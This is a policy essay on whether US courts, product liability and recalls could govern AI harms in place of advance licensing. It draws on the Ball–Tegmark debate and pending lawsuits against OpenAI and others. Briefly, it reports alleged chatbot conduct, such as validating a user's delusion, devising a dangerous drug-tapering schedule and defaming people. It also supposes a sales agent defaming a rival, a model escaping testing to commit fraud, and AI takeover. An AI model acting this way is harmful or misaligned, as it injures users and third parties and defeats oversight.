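# Common law and tort liability as an alternative to licensing AI in advance

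## How lawsuits, recalls and licences each control risk

American law can control the risks of a new technology before any harm occurs (ex ante), for instance by requiring tests or a licence, or afterwards (ex post), for instance through a lawsuit. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who worked in the White House in 2025, have argued since 2023 that the country should rely first on courts for artificial intelligence. They want judges, the existing rules on defective products, and recalls to deal with AI harms as they appear, instead of a new agency that would license AI models before release. Both have qualified and revised their positions over time.

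The courts would mostly apply common law, which judges make by deciding cases, each decision guiding later ones. The relevant branch is tort law, which covers wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which an injured person can sue for compensation. An invented case helps to compare a lawsuit with a recall and a licence. A developer sells clinics an AI agent that answers patients' questions about their medication. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis has a prescription for methotrexate, which patients with her condition take once a week. The agent sends her an instruction to take it every day. She does so for nine days and ends up in hospital with damaged bone marrow.

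### Negligence

Her most dependable claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, lists four elements she must prove: the developer owed her a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach caused her injury, and she suffered injury or loss.

Duty is easy to establish here. A company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*), so it does not matter that the patient never signed a contract with the developer. The lack of a contract would matter if the agent had only cost her money or caused her distress, because negligence law recognises a duty against purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier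 of Artificial Intelligence*).

To establish breach, her lawyers would ask what a careful developer would have done, whether this one tested the agent on drugs with weekly schedules, and whether other clinics had reported similar mistakes. Courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and often give even more weight to the violation of a safety statute. Nobody has to explain why the neural network produced the word "daily". Ramakrishnan compares the problem to suits over badly supervised employees, in which courts look at training and accident rates rather than how the employee's brain works.

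The patient must prove that the instruction led to the overdose and the overdose to her injury, which chat logs and medical records would probably show. She must also prove that the developer's breach caused the injury. If the breach was a skipped round of testing, she has to show that the tests would have exposed the error and that the developer would then have fixed the agent or held it back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this is so hard to prove with opaque models that he would replace negligence with a stricter rule. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the causation requirement where it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a naval hospital's prescription told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. The appeals court held that when an act is negligent because it raises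 the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident follows, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

If she wins, the court awards damages to compensate her for hospital bills, lost earnings and pain, and in egregious cases a jury can add punitive damages. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to be careful. Economists express this deterrent purpose in a formula. If a firm spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care and *h* is the harm an accident does, the total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. The best level of care minimises this sum.

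In an invented example, one unchecked instruction in 10,000 causes a $500,000 injury, so the expected harm is $50 per instruction. Automatically comparing every dose with a drug reference costs $2 per instruction and cuts the injury rate to one in 100,000. Expected harm falls to $5, and the total cost, including the check, is $7. Adding a pharmacist's review for another $10 would halve the remaining risk but raise the total to $14.50. A court that applied the formula would therefore require the automatic comparison but not the pharmacist's review.

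### Defective products

The patient might also sue under product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for defects. In such a case, the jury examines the product more than the company's conduct. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a non-binding summary of the law that courts often follow, sorts defects into three categories. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter for law students, reprints the definitions.

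A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI includes, a builder said that the rear axle assembly of his nearly new pickup had come apart and made him crash. Ford said the crash had broken it. The jury awarded $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a malfunction alone was not enough to prove a manufacturing defect, and the trial judge had not asked jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's own specifications. For the dosing agent, a corrupted file on one clinic's server might qualify as a manufacturing defect. If the agent works just as its developer built it and gives the same wrong answer in every clinic, the problem is probably not a manufacturing defect.

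That problem would be a design defect, meaning that the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. Most courts apply some version of a risk-utility test, in which jurors weigh the design's benefits against its dangers. In the Restatement's version, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and show that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Our patient would propose the automatic comparison with a drug reference. The developer might answer that cancer specialists prescribe methotrexate in very different doses, so a crude limit would block correct instructions. The jury would then have to decide whether a better limit was feasible. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the alternative design requirement as especially demanding and not widely adopted, though scholars dispute how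 many states have adopted it.

A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A line at the foot of the screen about possible errors is unlikely to help the developer much if the developer knew that the agent confused weekly with daily schedules. A seller that learns of a substantial danger after the sale may also have to warn existing customers. Sharkey concludes from this that AI developers cannot stop paying attention to a model once they have tested and released it.

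Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, meaning that the defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it was careless. The tests for design and warnings are much closer to negligence, since both depend on what was reasonable. Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts hesitate to add new activities and seldom apply this kind of liability to dangerous objects that the maker has already sold.

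In the example above, a developer that installs the $2 comparison has met its duty under negligence, and patients bear the remaining $5 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays that $5 as well. It would install the comparison under either rule, but strict liability raises the price of the agent, so some clinics that found the agent barely worth having will stop using it.

Courts have not settled whether an AI agent is a "product", because they have traditionally separated products from services and intangible things. A federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in 2025, but Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is still the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. A developer might also try to invoke Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others.

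### How one case affects other firms

A lawsuit against one developer can change the conduct of rivals that have not been sued, most clearly by setting a precedent. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a carmaker liable for negligence to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. As Sharkey recounts, the case broke down the old rule that only someone with a direct contract with the manufacturer could sue, which exposed many manufacturers besides Buick to lawsuits. Similarly, if a state appeals court found a dosing agent defective because it lacked a reference check, the ruling would put developers of every similar agent in that state on notice.

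The great majority of viable claims end in a settlement, which creates no precedent but still gives other developers an idea of what a similar injury costs. Insurers may respond by raising premiums or requiring particular safeguards. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, describes private insurers as already setting and monitoring safety standards in place of government. Once most developers have adopted a safeguard, it becomes industry custom, and a developer's failure to adopt it becomes evidence of negligence.

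### Recalls

A recall is the withdrawal or repair of a product already sold. Makers begin many recalls themselves, sometimes because a regulator could order one. In the United States, different agencies can order recalls for different classes of goods. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can require recalls of motor vehicles under a statute of 1966, as Ramakrishnan notes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has a comparable power over consumer goods, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one over food and medical devices. For most prescription drugs, the FDA can only ask the manufacturer for a recall.

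None of these powers covers AI models as a class, so whether a regulator could take the dosing agent off the market would depend on its intended use. Software that directs a patient's treatment can count as a medical device, and the FDA can order a device off the market when it finds a reasonable probability of serious injury or death. If the developer had sold the same model as a general-purpose assistant, the FDA's authority would be much more doubtful.

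An effective recall protects patients at every clinic at once, without any of them having to sue. But the woman in hospital still needs a tort claim to recover her losses. A recall also depends on somebody noticing and reporting a pattern in the errors.

### Licences

Licensing requires an authority to approve an activity or product before it goes ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of requiring companies to seek permission before they develop or deploy AI systems that are especially likely to threaten national security. If medical agents needed a licence, our developer would have had to apply before any clinic used the system and submit evidence that it was safe. That evidence might include error rates on realistic prescriptions and proof that dangerous doses reached a pharmacist before they reached a patient.

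Licensing therefore shifts the burden of proof from the patient to the developer. A patient who sues must show that the developer was careless or the agent defective, and she loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under licensing, the developer must show the authority that the agent is safe enough, and inconclusive evidence keeps it off the market. This spares some patients injury but deprives others of an agent that would have caught their doctors' mistakes. Patients in the second group are hard to identify because no visible accident happened to them.

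A licence also protects only against the dangers its drafters thought to include. An authority concerned with national security would test a model for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and might approve it without anyone asking about weekly drugs. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue that this need for prediction is a particular problem for general-purpose technologies, where a rule written in advance can easily be too broad. They add that developers pay to comply with advance rules and usually pass the expense on to customers, while under liability the victim bears the harm first and then has to seek compensation.

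### Shavell's four tests

The standard framework for choosing between liability and regulation comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The framework bases the choice on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when private parties know more than officials about the danger and the cost of reducing it. A regulator has to work out in advance which precautions are worth requiring, whereas a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm that occurred and can leave the choice of precautions to the firm. An AI developer usually knows its own model best, although the FDA may well know more about a drug such as methotrexate.

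Scholars disagree about whether liability makes firms use this advantage. Sharkey values lawsuits for drawing out information about risks, because firms that fear being sued will keep testing and monitoring their products. Ramakrishnan worries that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers, because the evidence they produce could be used against them in court. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how readily courts penalise firms for failing to investigate.

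The ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. A start-up with $5 million in assets that could cause $50 million of injuries has a financial reason to guard against only a tenth of the harm. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The problem is worst for catastrophes, whereas most AI developers have enough money to pay one patient's hospital bill.

Injurers may also never be sued. The patient might blame her illness on arthritis, or never learn that software wrote the message sent under her clinic's name. Other victims know what happened, but their losses are too small for a lawyer to take the case. Each claim that nobody brings weakens the incentive to take care, so a rule that officials enforce has an advantage over lawsuits in these situations.

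Liability generally costs less to run than licensing, because courts and lawyers become involved only after an injury, while a licensing authority must examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. This advantage shrinks when harm is widespread, since thousands of separate suits over the same dosing error would probably cost far more than one inspection.

Shavell judged that American practice broadly followed these considerations: it left ordinary accidents mainly to tort and put serious hazards to health or the environment under direct regulation. The dosing agent fits neither group neatly. Its developer knows more about the model than a regulator does and can pay for a single injury, but some victims will never find out what hurt them, and the danger is to health.

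Mixed results of this kind are a reason to use both systems. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that regulation falls short because regulators know too little, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full. Using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator can set a minimum standard that suits the ordinary firm, and the threat of a lawsuit then pushes firms with riskier products to exceed it.

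Prescription drugs are subject to both advance approval and lawsuits. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's evidence from clinical trials before a drug goes on sale. Trials cannot reveal every danger, because far more people, and more varied ones, take the drug afterwards, so the manufacturer must keep watching for new risks and revise its label. Patients it failed to warn can sue. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a manufacturer whose label the FDA had approved, noting that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers had better access to information about their own. Sharkey would use the same arrangement for AI, with lawsuits filling the gap until advance rules exist. Van der Merwe and colleagues also want both, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

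## The argument for courts before licences

Thierer and Ball would make the opposite choice for AI models, at least for now. The case for doing so has four premises. Thierer has done most to defend the first, that existing law already covers most AI harms. Ball has done most to defend the next two, that rules written before anyone has experience of a technology will be wrong and hard to undo, and that a licensing agency would end up serving ends other than safety. The fourth, that lawsuits cost less than regulation, comes mainly from the libertarian magazine Reason, and Ball has serious doubts about what lawsuits would cost the AI industry.

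### Existing law already covers most AI harms

Thierer set out this premise in the R Street Institute's *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (April 2023). He pointed out that the United States has no Federal Computer Commission. Companies can generally sell new computers and electronics without permission, and the law deals with harms when they appear. He wanted the same treatment for AI, though he allowed that some advance limits might eventually become necessary.

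Thierer's list of remedies begins with the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Reason's *Did Chuck Schumer Just Come Out Against Top-Down AI Licensing?* (2023) quotes the part of the list that courts enforce: product liability, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty, property and contract law, and other torts. In May 2025, he added civil rights laws in his testimony to a House hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership". He cited a joint statement in which the heads of four federal enforcement agencies said their existing authority extended to automated systems.

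That testimony supported a moratorium on new state AI rules. A month earlier, Thierer had said in comments to a House working group that existing laws and remedies would stay in force during such a "learning period".

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, discusses ChatGPT's false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been imprisoned for bribery. Defamation law has never required a human author. A plaintiff must show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case about a phone book that printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The misprint could be libel, and he sees no reason to treat a chatbot's error differently.

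Cases are harder when nobody can trace the fault. Dickinson imagines a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle and hits another vehicle. A court could leave the loss with the victim, impose strict liability, or presume carelessness because such accidents rarely happen without it. In litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, a federal court let the claims proceed although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the software bug. Dickinson is content to leave the choice to judges. But these rules would produce different results in the same case, and a developer cannot yet tell which one a court will apply.

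The gap is larger for recalls. In the summary of his 2023 R Street Institute study, Thierer expected agencies' power to recall products to be particularly important. The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, shows how much depends on which powers an agency has. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, finding the cars unsafe for public roads and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise paused driverless rides nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software.

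California could act quickly because it requires permits for driverless cars and can suspend those permits. Cruise itself decided to pause nationwide. It also began the recall itself, under the federal statute that lets regulators order recalls. The pedestrian could seek damages in tort, but her claim would not have taken the cars off the road within weeks.

The quickest official response therefore came from a licensing system. Ball and Thierer can answer that California licensed a use of AI, driving on public roads, and not the underlying model. Ball illustrates this distinction with a sandwich shop, where health inspectors regulate the restaurant but nobody regulates its computers for their part in ordering the ham. A suspension can also reduce safety. Waymo, a rival of Cruise, has reported that its driverless cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If a suspended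 fleet had a similar advantage, passengers who switched to ordinary taxis would be less safe.

General-purpose chatbots do not need a permit that a regulator could suspend, and no regulator has clear authority to recall them. The nearest substitute is probably action by the FTC, which has sometimes made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, as in its 2021 settlement with the photo app company Everalbum. But to get such an order, the FTC must build a case of unfair or deceptive conduct against an individual company. Thierer's premise is therefore much stronger for cars and medical devices than for the general-purpose models that licensing proposals usually target.

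By September 2025, Thierer was asking for some new law himself. In his testimony for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads", he urged Congress to override state rules on frontier models and put a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in charge of the models' safety and security. He also said Congress could consider transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules".

### Rules written before experience will be wrong

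In a late-2025 debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, Ball described the order in which he thinks law should develop. Liron Shapira hosted the debate, titled *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. First, people build a technology and spread it through the economy. When some uses cause demonstrated harm, lawsuits deal with it. Companies, courts and others gradually agree on standards based on that experience, and the government eventually adopts them. Ball said that statutes limiting what anyone may build might follow. He expected the process to take a decade or more.

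He wants to wait because nobody yet knows what the rules would have to govern. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of models that learn new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this by letting a model consult a much longer record of its work, which would require few changes to the rules. Or the model might continually alter its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so become a different system from the one its developer tested. A law that assumed the wrong design could push the industry in a bad direction and be difficult to repeal.

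Ball changes his mind when he thinks the evidence has changed. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature. A year later he supported a milder successor, SB 53. In between, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, from which he concluded that AI capabilities would advance quickly.

Dickinson bases his version of the premise on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people and cannot be collected in one place. To write good rules for driverless cars, legislators would need to understand the sensors, the software, local roads, local weather and how much risk different people will accept. Much of this knowledge emerges only through trial and error. Courts need less foresight because they decide one dispute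 at a time.

Early elevator laws are one of Dickinson's examples. Many states made it illegal for anyone under 18 to operate an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These rules look foolish now, but his notes also mention statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors. The history shows that legislators make mistakes with new machines, but it doesn't show that they should have waited to regulate them.

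The argument for waiting for experience may also apply to lawsuits. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who has written with Thierer against state AI bills, considers the norms of AI development too immature even for tort law. A jury with no settled practice to consult may have to invent its own standard of reasonable care. Strict liability, which Gabriel Weil favours, would avoid this problem because the court would not have to judge the developer's precautions, though it would still have to decide which harms the rule covers and whether the AI caused them.

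### The "FDA for AI"

Tegmark wants an advance check modelled on drug approval. A company would give independent experts quantitative evidence about its system's benefits and dangers, and the experts would decide whether the system could go on sale. For a very powerful system, the company would have to show that it could keep the system under control. Tegmark argues that this avoids having to define "superintelligence" in a statute, because the law would list only unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons.

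Ball replied that regulators do not normally ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials check many of a plane's parts, such as the turbine blades, against technical standards, but do not require proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody has comparable standards for a system that can write software, give medical advice and draft contracts. He also thinks the FDA itself shows how old assumptions become hard to change. Its trials measure average effects across large groups, which suits a drug for a common disease but not a treatment designed for one patient's cancer.

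Tegmark used thalidomide to show what approval is for, but he greatly overstated the harm it did in the United States. He said the drug, given to pregnant women for nausea, had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data and never approved the application. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States, which happened largely because the company had been free to give doctors samples for supposed research.

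The true story supports Tegmark's proposal better than his own version does, since an official with the power to refuse approval spared Americans most of a drug disaster. It also fits Ball's sequence, because Kelsey's power came from a 1938 statute that Congress passed after an earlier drug, a poisonous liquid medicine, had killed about 100 people.

Tegmark accepts learning in this way from cars and most AI tools, but he argues that it fails when a single mistake is too many, as he believes is the case with hydrogen bombs and superintelligence. The two men disagree mainly about how likely such a mistake is. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, whereas Tegmark thought the chance of losing control without regulation was above 90%. Ball accepted that liability is a poor remedy for the most extreme risks, but he would address the foreseeable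 ones at physical chokepoints, for example by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for pathogens.

### A licensing agency would serve other ends

An agency can end up serving the companies it regulates, a failure economists call regulatory capture. Large firms can afford lobbyists and compliance departments, so they help write the rules and then cope with them better than small rivals do. Dickinson points to a Mississippi law requiring social media services to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the major platforms, left the state rather than comply.

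Ball worries more about groups outside the industry. He expects teachers, actors, therapists and others whose jobs AI threatens to use every power the government has to protect themselves, and an agency able to block a model would be an obvious target. He asked Tegmark to imagine the Supreme Court voting on whether a new model was likely to take over the world. That would not trouble Ball much, because he thinks the justices would unanimously let a safe model through. But a board that included union representatives and could consider job losses might block the same model. Ball does not think protecting some jobs is necessarily wrong, but he wants legislators to decide the matter openly rather than leave it to an agency created to prevent catastrophes.

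Thierer's 2023 study describes how the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, used to send stations letters asking about their programming and hinting that they might reconsider it. Because broadcasters knew the agency could take away their licences, it could influence what they aired without issuing a formal order, which they might have challenged in court as censorship.

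Tegmark agreed that Ball's fear was realistic and suggested starting with a single light requirement: a company would have to make a good quantitative case that its model would not overthrow the government. Ball doubts that such a narrow mandate would survive democratic politics. But his own evidence shows that interest groups can win protection without an agency. He cites laws that the Nevada and Illinois legislatures passed to stop chatbots from providing mental health services, which he regards as protection for therapists. Without a licensing agency, these groups would lose one way to protect themselves, perhaps a powerful one, but they could still turn to legislatures.

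### Lawsuits cost less than regulation

Reason concedes that American tort law is notoriously expensive, but considers it cheaper than regulation. Its 2023 article compares tort costs of $443 billion in 2020, or 2.1% of GDP, with $1.927 trillion for federal regulation, or 8% of GDP. Both figures come from groups that had a reason to prefer a high number. The tort figure is from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits. The regulation figure is a 2022 estimate by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that campaigns against regulation.

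The totals also measure different things. The tort figure includes compensation, which is a cost to the defendant but income for the injured person. The regulatory figure covers all federal rules, including those on pollution and banking, and only part of it comes from licensing products before sale. Neither total subtracts benefits, so a new rule that cost carmakers $1 billion and prevented $5 billion of injuries would make regulation look more expensive.

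Even perfect totals would mostly show how much the country uses each system. To compare them for AI, one would need to know how much each system would spend to prevent the same harm, and how much harm would remain. Shavell's point that courts act only after an injury is a better reason to expect lawsuits to cost less, at least when injuries are rare.

### Ball's case against unrestricted liability

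Ball called unrestricted tort liability an enormous risk to the AI field in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay published earlier in 2025 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He expects AI models to become part of almost every industry, as electricity did, and he thinks no developer could bear the risk of everything its customers do with them.

Another Hyperdimensional essay from that year illustrates the problem. A struggling company tells its AI sales agent to be more aggressive, and in a few of its many thousands of conversations the agent defames a competitor. The fault might lie with the company, with the start-up that built the agent, or with the developer of the underlying model. Ball expects the competitor's lawyers to pursue the developer, because it has the most money. Outside investors may fund the suit in return for a share of the damages and keep it going longer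 than the competitor could afford. The jury will see the injured business but not the benefits the model brings to millions of other users. If the developer loses, one judge's opinion may change how the whole industry works without a vote by any elected official.

This is a problem for the argument that courts should come first. A judge can also make a premature rule, and Ball acknowledges that only legislation can reliably undo it. He would still hold developers liable for their own misconduct, for instance if a model escaped during an internal test and began to defraud people. But he objects to making them liable for misuse by their customers. American law has largely protected railways, telephone networks and power companies from that kind of liability.

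He has proposed several replacements. In one, developers would accept a central regulator, perhaps like the FDA, in exchange for a safe harbour (protection from liability for those who meet a stated standard) or firm limits on what they could owe. This comes close to the system he opposed in the debate with Tegmark later that year, and he recognised that interest groups might capture the regulator. In a looser version, companies or a standards body would write down best practices, and following them would protect a firm from liability. A start-up with a better idea could ignore these practices and rely on its insurance. Ball worries that courts would gradually erode the protection, as they have with earlier limits on liability.

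Ball's more experimental idea is to return to contracts. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate who pays for which harms, so a florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. Developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. A commenter on the essay objected that the hardest cases involve injured people who never signed anything. Ball had suggested that contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the negotiation would not protect them unless legislators set minimum terms. Ball also said that the scheme would not cover catastrophes on its own.

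Ball's most developed proposal relies on private supervisory bodies. Several would compete to certify developers, and the government would license and audit the certifiers instead of the models. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that stayed out would remain fully exposed to lawsuits. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested borrowing a practice from bank supervision, in which an examiner privately warns a bank about something that breaks no rule but could grow into a serious problem, then checks again some months later. Ball hopes that competition would keep the certifiers efficient and make them harder to capture. But it could also make them lenient, since developers would choose who inspects them, and preventing this would depend largely on how closely the government watched the certifiers.

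## Whether liability reaches AI companies, and how quickly

In looking for alternatives to lawsuits, Ball assumes that lawsuits will reach AI developers. In his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in September 2025, he said that liability had played little part in governing digital technology, partly because of Section 230. He expected that most of what had protected software developers would not protect AI developers. As evidence, he noted that judges had not simply thrown out the first tort suits against AI companies, though he thought those suits would take years to resolve.

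### Why Section 230 fits AI badly

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted Kenneth Zeran's phone number in advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and sued AOL for leaving the posts up. He lost, even though he had told the company about them.

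An AI developer will struggle to show that somebody else provided its model's answers, because Section 230 defines a provider of content as anyone responsible even in part for creating it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 did not protect a flat-sharing website from a discrimination claim over questions that made users state their sex and sexual orientation, because the site had written the questions. The court ruled that Section 230 did protect the site from claims over what users typed in an open comments box.

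If the patient in the methotrexate example had read about a daily dose on a patients' forum, Section 230 would protect the forum, and she could sue only the person who wrote the post. When the clinic's agent composes the instruction, there is no such writer to sue. The developer might argue that the words came from its training data or from the patient's question, but nobody in the training data wrote this instruction, and her question didn't suggest the wrong answer. The developer would have a better argument if the agent had accurately quoted the forum.

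Stan wrote in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (June 2026) that courts had rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbots. That overstates the best-known ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, because the company relied on a free speech defense and did not ask the judge to apply Section 230.

Ball compared AI with websites, which have also lost some of their legal protection. Mike Masnick, whose posts appear among Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, considers early dismissal of bad lawsuits the main benefit of Section 230. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a company that loses a Section 230 argument in the trial court therefore cannot appeal at once and must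 keep paying to fight the case.

### Software's other protections

Section 230 never protected a company from claims about its own software, but such claims were still rare. Ball gave three reasons in Hyperdimensional. Software companies disclaim liability in the contracts that users accept. Tort law deals mostly with physical harm, which ordinary software seldom causes. Lawyers have also found it hard to say what a careful programmer would have done.

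Contracts protect AI developers less when the victim never accepted one. In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. A disclaimer in Soelberg's agreement with OpenAI would not ordinarily bind her estate.

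Chatbots also give advice that can lead to physical injury. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the drug she needed to stay alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Someone who only lost money because of a chatbot's bad tax advice would still find it hard to sue for negligence.

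There is no settled standard of care for AI developers, but plaintiffs can measure developers' conduct against their public promises. Several states now suing OpenAI say it did not fulfil its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

Developers have several defences that do not depend on Section 230. Three suits blame ChatGPT for helping the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. This defence is stronger in a shooting than in the methotrexate case, because the gunman made a separate decision to kill, while the patient only followed instructions.

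### What courts have decided so far

A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a lawsuit at the start. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether the law would then allow damages. If the judge denies the request, the plaintiff has won only the right to continue. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it. Binding precedent comes from appeals courts, not from settlements or jury verdicts.

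*Lemmon v. Snap* produced such a precedent before chatbots were common. Three young men died in 2017 when their car hit a tree at more than 100 miles per hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Two families sued, arguing that the filter encouraged dangerous driving, and the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit revived it because the parents' claim was about Snap's design of the filter and did not depend on anything a user had published. The appeals court decided only that the suit could go ahead, although Ball wrote that Snap had been found liable.

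In *Garcia*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. The judge let most of the claims continue. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed her reasoning, so OpenAI could still argue later that year, in the same state, that a chatbot is not a product.

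Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months, killed himself. OpenAI replied that he had misused the service and broken its terms, and listed Section 230 among its defences. A San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). There were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

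Even when liability law applies to an AI developer, the plaintiff may recover nothing. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge reviewed the evidence and ruled for OpenAI without a trial, because the journalist had not believed the statement, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown negligence or any loss.

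Tesla, by contrast, has lost at trial over a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Because a car is plainly a product, the verdict does little to settle how the law treats chatbots.

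State governments have begun to sue as well, relying mainly on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, and a federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida's attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If the court agreed, OpenAI would face something close to the advance check that Ball and Thierer oppose, without a vote by any legislature.

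Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The complaints also cover children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026) reports that Texas had also sued by the end of the month.

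### The objection that courts are too slow

| Case | Filed | Main ruling so far | Time from filing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lemmon v. Snap* | May 2019 | Appeals court revived the suit, May 2021 | 2 years | Precedent in the Ninth Circuit |
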